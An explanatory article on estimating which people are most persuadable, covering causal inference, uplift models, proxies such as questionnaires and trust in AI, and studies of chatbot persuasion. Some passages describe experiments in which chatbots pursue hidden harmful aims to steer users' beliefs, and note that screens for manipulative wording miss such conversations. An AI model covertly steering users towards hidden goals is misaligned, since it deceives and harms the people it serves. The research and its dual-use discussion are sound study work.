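# Estimating which users are most persuadable, and the risks of knowing

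## What persuadability is and why it cannot be seen directly

Persuadability is how much a given attempt to persuade changes a person's belief or behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it. Advertisers, election campaigns, health services and, more recently, developers of AI chatbots try to estimate it, usually so they can focus on the people their efforts will persuade. The methods come from the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They also raise an ethical problem, because a list of easily persuaded people is useful to anyone who wants to persuade them, including swindlers.

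The definition requires a comparison that nobody can make for a single person. Suppose a clinic texts a patient, Ana, to say that her flu vaccination is due, and Ana books an appointment the following week. Whether the text persuaded her depends on what she would have done without it, which nobody can observe because the clinic did send it. She had no appointment before the text and had one after it, but she may have been planning to book anyway.

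The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined a causal effect as the difference between a person's two potential responses, one with an intervention (the "treatment") and one with the alternative. An observer can only ever see one of the two, a difficulty usually known by Holland's name for it, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Persuadability is a treatment effect where the treatment is an attempt to persuade. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. For example, the text may have a large effect on Ana compared with silence, but almost none compared with a poster in the waiting room.

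In Holland's example of a causal effect that seems visible, someone flicks a switch, the light comes on, and few people doubt the connection. That confidence depends on assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and that observing it dark first did not change how it responds to the switch. These are poor assumptions about people. If a clinic sends Ana nothing one autumn and a text the next, one autumn may have had a bad outbreak, and Ana may have caught flu in between. Sending nothing in the third year would not fix the comparison, because by then she remembers the text. The usual solution is to compare averages between groups of people, which does not show the effect on Ana herself.

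### Four kinds of people

When the outcome is yes or no, a person can respond to a reminder in only four ways. The marketing names in the table come from *Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 white paper by the analytics company Stochastic Solutions. The statistical names are the ones Imbens applied to data from a vaccine study in *Instrumental Variables* (2014).

| Kind of person | Vaccinated if reminded? | Vaccinated if not reminded? | Name in marketing | Name in statistics |
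|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only if reminded | Yes | No | Persuadable | Complier |
| Acts anyway | Yes | Yes | Sure Thing | Always-taker |
| Never acts | No | No | Lost Cause | Never-taker |
| Put off by the reminder | No | Yes | Sleeping Dog | Defier |

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the people in the last row as rare or pathological in many settings. Jun and Lee (2019), economists who study the influence of news media, assume in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that there are none. In their model, anyone who would vote Republican without watching Fox News would still do so after watching it. Marketers are less sure, because a phone call meant to keep a dissatisfied customer can remind the customer to leave. Similarly, a patient who meant to get vaccinated might resent being pestered and stay at home. The average effect of a reminder is the share of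 people it brings in minus the share it puts off, so an average near zero could come from a text that nobody reads or from one that brings in many people and puts off about as many.

Nobody can tell a person's row from their behaviour because, as Imbens points out, every observed behaviour is consistent with two types. Ana got the text and the vaccination, so she either needed the reminder or would have gone anyway. A patient who got the text and stayed away may be a firm refuser or have taken offence. Patients who got no text could belong to the second or fourth row if they turn up, and to the first or third if they don't.

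Assumptions can narrow down which type a patient is, but they don't always identify the persuadable ones. If the clinic assumes that reminders put nobody off, then a reminded patient who stays away must be someone who never acts, and an unreminded patient who turns up must be someone who acts anyway. The persuadable patients remain mixed in with the others. *Counting Defiers* (2024) considers a different assumption, that nobody in the sample is a never-taker. Every unreminded patient who stays away would then be someone a reminder would have brought in, and the clinic could identify them individually. This assumption is hard to believe for vaccination, since some people refuse whatever anyone sends them.

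People who are likely to act and people who are likely to change are therefore different groups. A clinic that ranks its patients by their chance of getting vaccinated will put those who need no reminder at the top of the list. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, argue that most targeted marketing makes this mistake. Companies model who bought after a mailing, then treat those buyers as people the mailing persuaded.

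The four kinds are also a simplification. Stochastic Solutions gives a more graded version, in which each customer has one probability of buying with the campaign and another without it. If Ana's chance of getting vaccinated is 40% without a text and 60% with one, her persuadability is 20 percentage points. Beliefs also come in degrees, so an argument about taxation might shift someone's agreement by a few points on a hundred-point scale. The graded version doesn't solve the problem of observation, because a person's probability of acting is no easier to observe than what they would have done in the other case.

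### A trait of the person, or of the pairing?

Holland's notation suggests that persuadability belongs to a combination of person, message, topic and moment, not to the person alone, as height does. The response a researcher measures belongs to a person paired with a treatment at a particular time. Ana might act on a text from her own doctor but ignore the same words from the health ministry. She might be easy to persuade about flu vaccines but impossible to persuade about travel vaccines, or open to the message in October but too busy to read it in December.

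The definition leaves open how much of the effect comes from Ana and how much from the rest of the combination. Some people may give way to nearly any message on nearly any subject, in which case an organisation could make one list and use it for years. Or the ranking may change with each new message, making a list useless once the campaign that produced it is over. The risks differ too, because if persuadability is a stable trait, a fraudster could make good use of a list that a charity had built for fundraising. Evidence from marketing, elections and chatbots is needed to establish whether the people most affected by one message are also most affected by another, on a different topic and at a later date.

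### Selection and tailoring

Selection means choosing which people to approach, and tailoring means changing the message to suit the person. The campaigns that Stochastic Solutions describes use only selection, since the company has one offer and decides which customers get it. A clinic that texts every patient, but mentions asthma to those who have it and grandchildren to grandparents, uses only tailoring. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also varied tailoring without selection. The researchers randomly assigned participants to advice-giving chatbots, only some of which received a profile of the user, and separately varied whether the chatbot had a hidden aim.

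Selection helps when one message moves some people more than others, while tailoring is useful when the best message differs from person to person. If a plain text works best on everybody, the clinic can still gain by choosing whom to text, but not by rewording the message. So success with selection is not evidence that tailoring works, or the reverse, and anyone assessing a claim about "targeting" needs to check which of the two the campaign did.

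Knowing why a persuasive effort had a small effect also helps in deciding how to improve it. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) discusses a Chinese school reform that changed the content of political education. Such a reform could shift average opinion only slightly because most students already held the view it taught, or because it persuaded few of those who did not. Better selection of students may help in the first case but does little in the second, where the curriculum itself needs changing.

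### Persuadable and vulnerable

*What's the Harm?* (2022), a work on the statistics of treatments in general, describes people with a positive individual effect as benefiting and people with a negative one as harmed. Those terms suit a medicine, but in persuasion a positive effect means only that the person moved in the direction the sender wanted. The effect is positive both for someone a salesman talks into a worthless insurance policy and for someone a clinic talks into a vaccination.

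Vulnerability is a condition or situation that makes a person more likely to be harmed by an attempt to influence them. It can occur separately from persuadability. A busy nurse who gets vaccinated only because a text arrives is persuadable by that text but in no danger from it. A recently widowed man with his savings in one account may be unmoved by a particular investment pitch, but he would still be ruined if a more convincing one succeeded.

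Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish the vulnerabilities that all humans share from those that come with a position in society, such as poverty, and those that come from one person's history, habits or personality. They add that these can compound, since communities under closer surveillance leave behind more data about their members' individual vulnerabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds financial, social or emotional desperation, which exposes people to pressure. These vulnerabilities exist before any message arrives and may well make certain messages more effective, but that effect has to be measured. It would also be a mistake to treat every persuadable person as weak, because that would class sensible people as needing protection. The encyclopedia warns that talk of manipulation can become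 an excuse for overriding people's choices, especially those of people outside the elite.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and two accounts come up repeatedly in work on technology. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence. A persuader appeals openly to another person's power to decide, with arguments or incentives the person can weigh, while a manipulator covertly gets around that power, typically by exploiting a weakness in how the person thinks or feels. In their view, it is manipulative for the ride-hailing company Uber to show drivers a map that blends current and predicted demand so as to mislead them about surge prices. They don't consider it clearly manipulative to line up a driver's next trip before the current one ends, because drivers can see what is going on.

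In his 1996 account, the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards proper to them. A belief should be true, and an emotion should fit the situation. In his broader "Mistake Account" of 2025, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or giving in to pressure against one's better judgement.

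The accounts disagree about nagging. A teenager who pesters a parent for a phone is hiding nothing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such cases, along with guilt trips and peer pressure, as a serious obstacle for the hidden-influence view. Susser and colleagues reply that people who can see the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or have let bad reasons move them. They offer their own counterexample, in which friends secretly arrange for a woman who already thinks she should drink less to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol. She ends up with true beliefs and a better decision, but would still feel manipulated if she found out. Both sides' cases are hard to dismiss, and a workable definition of manipulation covers influence that is hidden or exploits a weakness, as opposed to open persuasion that the person can assess.

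Manipulation concerns how an influence works, while persuadability concerns how far it moves someone. Susser and colleagues accept that a person can be manipulated and still make the choice they would have made anyway, in which case the treatment effect is zero. An honest reminder can have a large effect, so the size of a measured effect does not establish whether the influence was manipulative.

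Estimates of persuadability can turn an acceptable practice into a manipulative one. Uber sent drivers messages urging them to keep working towards an arbitrary earnings goal. Susser and colleagues find these messages acceptable because they were neither hidden nor very targeted, but would judge differently if the company secretly timed them to the days when a driver's bills fell due. Software that tries many versions of a notification and selects the one that keeps the most drivers working could arrive at the same timing without anyone intending it. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, but others would fault the designer for not taking enough care.

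### Who wants the estimates

Advertisers want estimates of persuadability because contacting people costs money, and sending a discount to someone who was going to buy anyway wastes both the discount and the postage. Campaigns want them because they have limited volunteers and time. A bank's fraud team would like to know which customers a caller posing as the bank could talk into a transfer, and which of those customers would listen to a warning. AI developers need to know how far their chatbots shift users' beliefs, and for which users, whether they mean to sell that influence or limit it. Shen and colleagues had language models predict that shift. Regulators mostly have to judge other people's estimates and work out whether a company is profiting from its customers' weaknesses.

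This makes the estimates dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used to protect people or to harm them. The bank's fraud team needs a list of the customers whom a fraudulent caller could most easily talk into a transfer, so that it can decide whom to warn and whose payments to delay. A criminal who got hold of the list would ring the same people in the same order, and any improvement in its accuracy would help the criminal as much as the bank. Chatbots present the same difficulty, as Shen and colleagues note, because whatever lets a system adapt to a user also lets it steer that user towards someone else's hidden goal. But if the bank never makes the list, it cannot tell which customers most need a warning, and criminals can still find them by ringing numbers at random.

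## Choosing between traits, stated opinions and measured response

Nobody can observe persuadability directly, so organisations usually rank people by a proxy that is easy to record and that they hope goes along with it. A campaign might look for undecided voters, and a shop might look for customers who click on its adverts. Organisations can instead measure response by randomly choosing who gets the message, then looking for the kinds of people it affected most. This costs more because they must record outcomes for many people, including some who don't get the message.

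| Proxy | What it records | What it costs | How it can miss the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility questionnaire | How people describe their own habits | Several minutes of each person's time | People may not know how they respond, and the questions concern no particular message |
| Misinformation test | How well people tell true headlines from false ones | A few minutes of each person's time | Someone who already believes a claim has no further to move |
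| Personality inferred from text or online behaviour | An estimate of a trait | Little money, but a serious intrusion on privacy | Errors in the estimate add to any weakness in the link between trait and response |
| Undecided or middling opinion | Where people stand now | One survey question | Some undecided people ignore every message |
| Past clicks or purchases | What people did, often after an earlier message | Almost nothing, since companies hold the records | Many of them would have acted anyway |
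| Trust in AI | An attitude to the source | A few survey questions | Trust changes with experience |
| A language model's guess | A reading of a profile or conversation | A small fee per person | The model has no record of what the person would have done otherwise |

Ranking people by past behaviour is the cheapest option, but it mistakenly targets those who are likely to act rather than those a message would persuade. Companies make the same mistake when they ring the customers most likely to leave without asking which of them a call would persuade to stay.

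### Why a before-and-after change misleads

Researchers who test a proxy often ask people for an opinion, show them an argument and ask again. The difference between the two answers may not measure a person's persuadability, because answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the argument.

One reason is regression to the mean. Suppose a clinic asks patients to rate from 0 to 100 how worthwhile flu vaccination is, and each answer combines a settled view with random error from mood or carelessness. Patients who answer 90 are more likely to have overstated their settled view than understated it, so on average they will answer lower next time. If the average answer is 50 and settled views account for 70% of the variation, their expected second answer is 50 + 0.7 × (90 − 50) = 78. That is a drop of 12 points without any attempt to persuade them, and patients who answered 10 will rise to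 22 on average. Any trait that goes with strong opinions will therefore seem to predict change.

Some participants also work out what the researcher hopes to see and oblige, which is called a demand effect. Others have no real opinion and make up a new one each time someone asks.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer reasoning questions, rate their confidence and then discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. On the last question, the chatbot always argued against the student's answer. In the first experiment, students switched to its answer 79% of the time. But the researchers had chosen a question on which the student felt unsure, and they estimated that students would have switched 40% of the time by chance. Their formula for the chance of switching is (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is confidence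 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone entirely unsure would switch half the time and someone certain never would. Every student had the conversation, so the researchers had to assume this chance rate rather than measure it. Subtracting it roughly halves the apparent effect.

An untreated comparison group lets researchers observe, rather than assume, what opinions would be without the persuasive conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares people's average opinion after a persuasive conversation with that of people who had none. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Regression to the mean affects both groups alike, so it cancels out when they are compared. Demand effects may remain, because only one group hears an argument.

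A comparison group can also reverse a ranking. For example, agreeable patients might raise their rating of vaccination by 20 points after reading a leaflet and disagreeable ones by 12, which makes the agreeable patients look more persuadable. But if agreeable patients who got no leaflet raised their ratings by 15 points and disagreeable ones by 4, the leaflet itself moved agreeable patients by 5 points and disagreeable ones by 8. Most of the evidence on traits comes from studies that cannot rule out such a reversal.

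### Questionnaires

Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), mainly to study why people fall for fraud. The full scale has 54 items in ten groups, and a brief version has 30. The items cover traits and attitudes such as self-control, views on advertising and "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). The researchers took them from older questionnaires and tried them on 779 online workers, most of them born in India or the United States.

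The scale was highly reliable, meaning that people answered related items consistently, but this does not show that it measures persuadability. To check its validity, Modic and colleagues compared scores with people's own reports of finding scams plausible, replying to them and losing out. This comparison is weak evidence about treatment effects, partly because losing money to fraud depends on which fraudsters get in touch, and partly because the same people supplied both the scores and the reports.

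*The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* uses a different scale, with 26 items about six techniques such as scarcity and appeals to authority. One item is "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures". Someone who follows authority without noticing would disagree with it. Another item is about keeping promises, which stubborn people may do as reliably as easily persuaded people.

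Jones and colleagues tested StP-II against actual persuasion by chatbots. Participants in three of their experiments filled it in after their conversations. Within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether people changed their answer. Across all three combined, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9-point higher chance of being persuaded. If scores follow a bell curve, choosing the higher-scoring half of participants instead of the lower-scoring half would raise the success rate by about 6 points. Most of the relationship came from need for cognition, as people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. The other nine groups of items added little.

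### Personality

Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, asked 1,199 Americans about slowing the economy to counter climate change and about free trade. Each respondent then read a counterargument to their own view and answered again. Nearly half gave the same answer, and 43% moved towards the counterargument. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 8 or 9% who moved away from it.

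This omission matters because if answers vary at random, some of the 43% moved by chance, and the number of people who moved the other way is the best clue to how many. The counterarguments also pushed people with strong views towards the middle, where regression to the mean would take them anyway. Nai and colleagues adjusted for each opinion's initial strength, which should remove part of this problem.

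The researchers found mostly small and inconsistent links with personality. Conscientious people were slightly less likely to be persuaded, but only when the researchers combined the two topics. Among people whose views moved, extraverts were more likely to cross to the other side and agreeable people were less likely to, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Openness and emotional stability had no clear effect. These results would be of little help to an organisation that wanted to choose people by personality, even if all the measured change were real persuasion.

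Software can also infer personality from what people write, with no questionnaire. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) does this for conversations in which one party asks the other for a donation. It uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes the conversation. The researchers had noticed in a few samples that people who seemed very low in agreeableness or very high in neuroticism were unlikely to be persuaded, so they flagged people who fit that pattern. By the third to fifth turn, this rule identified a large share of those who were not persuaded, though it missed some and wrongly flagged others.

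But by then the persuasion had already started. People tend to sound disagreeable when they refuse a request, whatever they are normally like, so the flags may reflect the refusal itself. That might help someone decide when to stop asking, but it doesn't help them choose whom to ask, which they have to do before the conversation starts.

### Undecided and unsure people

Campaigns often treat undecided voters as the persuadable ones, an assumption that Barack Obama's campaign tested. People may give a middling answer because they are weighing up the question, because they don't care about it, or because they firmly believe that both sides are wrong. In Nai and colleagues' survey, between 149 and 184 people gave the exact midpoint on each topic, and the researchers encouraged them to pick a side. Since leaving a neutral position is not the same as giving up a view, the researchers then repeated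 the analysis without these people and found similar results, though some effects were weaker.

Asking people how sure they are looks like an improvement on StP-II. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot persuaded less confident people more easily. Jones and colleagues estimate that, among people who began with the right answer, it persuaded 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. This 22-point gap is far larger than any found with StP-II.

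But unsure people also change their minds more often without any help. By the researchers' formula, people who are 50% confident would switch 25% of the time by chance, and people who are 90% confident would switch 5% of the time. Subtracting these chance rates leaves nearly equal effects of 57 and 55 points. Among people who began with the wrong answer, the same subtraction turns success rates of 83% and 77% into effects of 58 and 72 points, which makes the confident people look more persuadable. The formula may well overstate how often people switch by chance, so confidence may still be a useful proxy for persuadability. Whether it is depends on what people would have done without the chatbot, which the experiments did not measure.

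### Trust in AI

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian study in which 770 adults each had one conversation a week with a chatbot for four weeks, making 3,080 in all, about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Before each conversation, they answered questions about their personality, need for cognition and trust in large language models (LLMs). Afterwards, they used a slider to report how much the conversation had changed their views.

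In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict how much change people reported. The predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in the answers (R² = 0.34), with a typical error of 25 points out of 100. Trust in LLMs was among the strongest predictors. Agreeable people, extraverts and people with a high need for cognition also reported more change.

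The title claims more than the data support. The study had no untreated group, since every participant talked to one of four chatbots, assigned at random. It is also unclear whether the chatbots were meant to persuade anyone. The hidden instructions that Carrillo and colleagues list told them to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, be brief and stay on topic, but gave them no position to defend. A participant who reported a large change could therefore have moved in any direction. Carrillo and colleagues describe the answers as a subjective sense of having been influenced, and people who trust LLMs may just be more willing to say that one influenced them.

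The R² may also be too high. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth and repeats this until every part has been tested. Every participant contributed four sessions, and the researchers do not mention keeping each person's sessions in the same part. If the sessions were shuffled at random, over 99% of test sessions would come from someone with at least one other session in the training data. Age, household size and personality scores could then identify that person, letting the model reproduce how they usually answer. This could raise the R² a great deal. In a separate analysis, the recorded features of people and conversations explained 17% of the variation, or 55% when combined with a separate baseline for each person. The model might do noticeably worse on people who were not in its training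 data.

The participants were also unusually patient. The researchers kept the 770 of 2,644 registrants who completed all four sessions and passed the quality checks, and people who dislike chatbots may have been more likely to drop out.

Other studies contradict some of Talk2AI's findings about traits. Need for cognition was associated with more reported change in Talk2AI but with resistance in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Agreeable people reported more change in Talk2AI but were less likely to switch sides in Nai and colleagues' survey. This may be because the studies measured different outcomes. Someone who enjoys thinking could say that a conversation gave them plenty to consider and still refuse to adopt a wrong answer. If so, a list of people who feel influenced by chatbots would be a poor guide to whom chatbots can persuade.

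A trust score taken before the first conversation can also go out of date quickly. Jones and colleagues told participants after each conversation whether their answer was right. A chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it at first, but only 35% by the fourth conversation. For a chatbot that was always right, the share rose from 80% to 95%.

### A language model's guess

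Shen and colleagues tested whether language models can predict belief change, using a dataset they call PUPPET. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the chatbot GPT-4o. Across six conditions, the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, had a beneficial hidden aim or gave neutral, balanced advice, each with or without a user profile.

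Four language models then read each transcript, along with the statement and the person's starting rating, and predicted the final rating. The researchers ran the test with and without the person's profile, which included age, income, personality, moral values and life goals. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual shifts, where 1 is a perfect match, and the average size of the errors. The last row, calculated for comparison, gives the average error from guessing that nobody changes. That error is 15.7 points, the average amount ratings moved in either direction.

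| Predictor | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Average error without profile | Average error with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 15.6 | 15.3 |
| Guessing no change for anyone | none | none | 15.7 | 15.7 |

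The models predicted with some accuracy who moved and in which direction, but with little accuracy how far. Without profiles, two of the four had a larger average error than a guess of no change. The models' root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 20 to 22 points, slightly lower than that guess's error.

Even the correlations may overstate how well the models predict persuasion. People who start near the top of the scale have little room to move up, and regression to the mean tends to lower their later ratings, so the starting rating alone predicts some of the change. Shen and colleagues do not report how much. The models also read the whole conversation, in which users often reveal whether they are changing their minds. That could be useful for auditing a chatbot afterwards, but someone choosing whom to approach would have only the profile, and the profiles barely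 improved the predictions. Profiles might help more without a transcript, but the study did not test this.

The models also predicted each person's before-and-after shift, not a treatment effect. The two neutral conditions allow a fair comparison of averages between chatbots with and without a hidden aim, but there was no group without a conversation. Much of the movement in individuals may have been random variation, since the median shift was close to zero.

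Shen and colleagues also scored the conversations with nine measures from earlier work on deceptive, manipulative or persuasive language. Eight had essentially no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, an overall rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of only 0.137 with belief change. Random error in the ratings would weaken any measured relationship, but a company that screens its chatbot for manipulative wording may still miss the conversations that change users' minds.

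### What a proxy must show

A proxy for persuadability is worth using only if the treatment effect is larger among people who score high on it than among those who score low. Checking this takes a randomised experiment. A clinic that believes undecided patients are the persuadable ones could text a random half of them and a random half of everyone else. If the texts raise vaccination by 8 percentage points among the undecided and 2 points among the rest, the proxy is useful for choosing whom to text. If they raise it by 3 points in both groups, knowing who is undecided doesn't help the clinic choose, even if it predicts well who eventually gets vaccinated.

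The clinic has to record the proxy before sending any messages, and the result has to hold for patients whose data were not used to choose the proxy. An elaborate proxy should also predict better than a simple one, such as a single question about how sure the patient is. Because persuadability may depend on the combination of person and message, the clinic needs to test a proxy that works for flu texts again before using it for phone calls about cancer screening.

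Such tests need a lot of people. If half the clinic's patients score high and half score low, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' effects is twice as wide as on the overall effect, so estimating the difference as precisely takes four times as many patients. A clinic that can run an experiment that large may do better to use it to estimate response directly, from everything in its patients' records.

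## Estimating response from a randomised experiment

To measure response directly, a clinic can text some of its patients, leave the others alone and compare the two groups' vaccination rates. The comparison is misleading unless the clinic chooses whom to text at random. Suppose it texts only its most frequent visitors, who tend to get vaccinated anyway, and 30% of them would have done so without a text. If 27% get vaccinated after the text, it lowered their rate by 3 percentage points. But if only 6.7% of the other patients get vaccinated, comparing the two groups would suggest that the text raised vaccination by about 20 points.

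Random assignment solves this because both sets contain much the same mix of people, even in traits nobody recorded, such as fear of needles. Any difference in vaccination beyond what chance would produce must come from the text. The same is true within any group the clinic can pick out from its earlier records, so it can compare frequent visitors who were sent the text with frequent visitors who weren't.

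### The conditional average treatment effect

The average effect among people who share certain recorded characteristics is the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is 1 if a patient would get vaccinated after a text and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for no text. X stands for the patient's recorded characteristics, and E[… | X = x] means the average among patients whose characteristics are x. Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for one patient. But if chance decided who got the text (T = 1) and who did not (T = 0), the same average is a difference between two observable rates:

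τ(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) shows that, measured by average squared error, the best estimate of τ(x) is also the best available estimate of the effect on any one person with characteristics x. That estimate can still be far from the true effect on that person.

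The table shows an invented trial in which a clinic randomly sends a vaccination reminder to 10,000 patients and nothing to another 10,000. Beforehand, the clinic sorted patients by how often they visit into groups A (rarely), B (occasionally) and C (often).

| Group | Patients in each arm | Vaccinated without reminder | Vaccinated with reminder | Effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
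| A | 6,000 | 300 (5%) | 300 (5%) | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 420 (14%) | +4 | 0.8 |
| C | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 270 (27%) | −3 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 900 (9%) | 990 (9.9%) | +0.9 | 0.4 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the clinic repeated the trial with new patients. For group B it is √(0.14 × 0.86/3,000 + 0.10 × 0.90/3,000), or about 0.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so B's effect probably lies between 2.4 and 5.6 points.

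Group C's interval runs from −7 to +1. If the reminder made no difference to these patients, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would still occur about one time in seven, so the apparent backlash may be chance. Halving the standard error would take four times as many patients, or 40,000 in each arm.

The risk of a false finding grows with the number of groups an analyst looks at. Imai and Strauss (2011), in *Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects from Randomized Experiments*, warn against forming groups after seeing the results. If a reminder has no effect on any of 20 separate groups, an analyst who tests each group at the usual 5% level still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

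### Choosing whom to remind

A propensity model of the clinic's patients would rank group C first, because 30% of that group get vaccinated without a reminder. An uplift model would rank B first, then A, then C. If the clinic could afford only 1,000 texts for every 10,000 patients, sending them to C would reduce vaccinations by 30, while sending them to B would add 40.

For every 100 patients in the population, reminding only group B takes 30 texts and yields 1.2 extra vaccinations, while reminding everyone takes 100 texts and yields 0.9. The difference of 0.3 comes entirely from C's apparent backlash. If that was chance, both plans yield 1.2, and the only advantage of reminding just B is that it saves 70 texts.

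Some organisations instead approach the people least likely to act, reasoning that they need the most help. In the clinic's case that means group A, where the reminder has no effect. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a similar problem in a real experiment, in which New York community colleges sent randomly chosen students reminders to renew their financial aid. Using the 2017 data, on 25,167 students, the researchers estimated the effect of reminding only half of them. Choosing the half least likely to file for renewal would have achieved less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, worse than choosing at random. Choosing the half with the highest estimated effects would have achieved about 68%.

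Starting with the students most likely to file also worked well, probably because the reminders mainly helped people who were already close to filing. So a propensity model can do well if the people likely to act are also the ones whose behaviour a message changes. This was largely true in the financial aid experiment but not in the clinic's, and the researchers needed an experiment to find that out.

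Imai and Strauss list two further assumptions involved in using the results to plan a new campaign: that the people in the experiment represent those the campaign will approach, and that people with given characteristics will respond as they did before. If a clinic ran its trial during a bad flu season, group B might respond less in a mild one.

### Two models or one

Subtraction is enough when there are three large groups. But a clinic may hold dozens of facts about each patient, and even ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, which leaves about ten patients per combination in each arm. Analysts therefore use prediction algorithms, which draw on similar patients to estimate the rates for each combination. Künzel and colleagues use the term "meta-learners" for procedures that turn these predictions into estimates of treatment effects, because the procedures work with almost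 any prediction algorithm.

The two-model method, or T-learner, trains one model on the reminded patients and another on the unreminded ones. Each model uses a patient's characteristics to predict their chance of getting vaccinated. The estimated effect is the difference between the two predictions. For a patient in group B, this is 14% − 10% = 4 points. The method works well when people behave very differently with and without the treatment, and when both arms are large.

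Its weakness is that each model makes its own errors, which can look like differences in effect when one model's predictions are subtracted from the other's. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has the same effect on everyone, tested on ten treated people and many untreated ones. An analyst would reasonably fit a straight line to the ten treated people, but the untreated data support a more detailed curve with jumps in it. Subtracting one from the other produces false jumps in the estimated effect.

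The single-model method, or S-learner, trains one model on everybody, with the reminder as one more characteristic. The analyst then predicts each patient's outcome twice, once with the reminder and once without it, and takes the difference. Because it pools all the data, this method does well when the treatment has no effect on most people. But the algorithm may leave the reminder out of the model if other characteristics predict vaccination much better, and this pulls the estimates towards zero.

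A simple linear model that adds a fixed amount for the reminder will estimate an effect of 0.9 points for every patient in the clinic's trial, so the clinic can't use it to choose between them. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) describes two remedies. One is to add terms that let the effect vary with each characteristic, and the other is to use an algorithm that can find such variation itself.

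Künzel and colleagues proposed the X-learner for trials where one arm is much larger than the other. It starts with the same two models as the T-learner, then uses each model to estimate the unobserved outcomes of patients in the other arm. A patient in group B who got the reminder and was vaccinated has an outcome of 1, and the model of unreminded patients predicts a 10% chance of vaccination for her, so her estimated effect is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. A reminded patient who was not vaccinated has an estimated effect of 0 − 0.10 = −0.10. Since 14% of the reminded patients were vaccinated, the average is 0.14 × 0.90 − 0.86 × 0.10 = 0.04, the correct effect of 4 percentage points.

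The analyst does the same in reverse for the unreminded patients. The analyst then trains a new model on each set of values and takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions. When most patients are unreminded, the average gives more weight to the new model whose training values rely on the well-estimated model of unreminded patients. The new models can be simple if the effect follows a simple pattern, even if the pattern of vaccination is complicated.

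### Correcting for the chance of treatment

In the clinic's trial, every patient had the same chance of getting a reminder, but in many experiments that chance varies. In the 2018 round of the financial aid experiment, 90% of students in an early batch of colleges got reminders, compared with 75% in a late batch. Students from the late batch were therefore overrepresented in the group that got no reminder. If they were more likely to file even without a reminder, simply comparing the two groups would make the reminders look less effective than they were.

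The usual correction gives more weight to people who received what was unlikely for them. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, give the formula, where e(x) is the chance that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment:

Y × [T/e(x) − (1 − T)/(1 − e(x))]

The average of this quantity among people with characteristics x is τ(x). Statisticians call e(x) the propensity score, a confusing name because a propensity model predicts the outcome, not the treatment. In the clinic's trial e(x) is 0.5, so a vaccinated patient counts as +2 if reminded and −2 if not, and an unvaccinated patient counts as 0. The average in group B is (420 × 2 − 300 × 2)/6,000, which is again 0.04.

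An analyst can train any prediction algorithm on these values, but they are very noisy, and the method performed poorly in Künzel and colleagues' simulations. The method does even worse when some people have a tiny chance of treatment. At e(x) = 0.05, each treated person who acts counts as +20, so a few such people can dominate the estimate.

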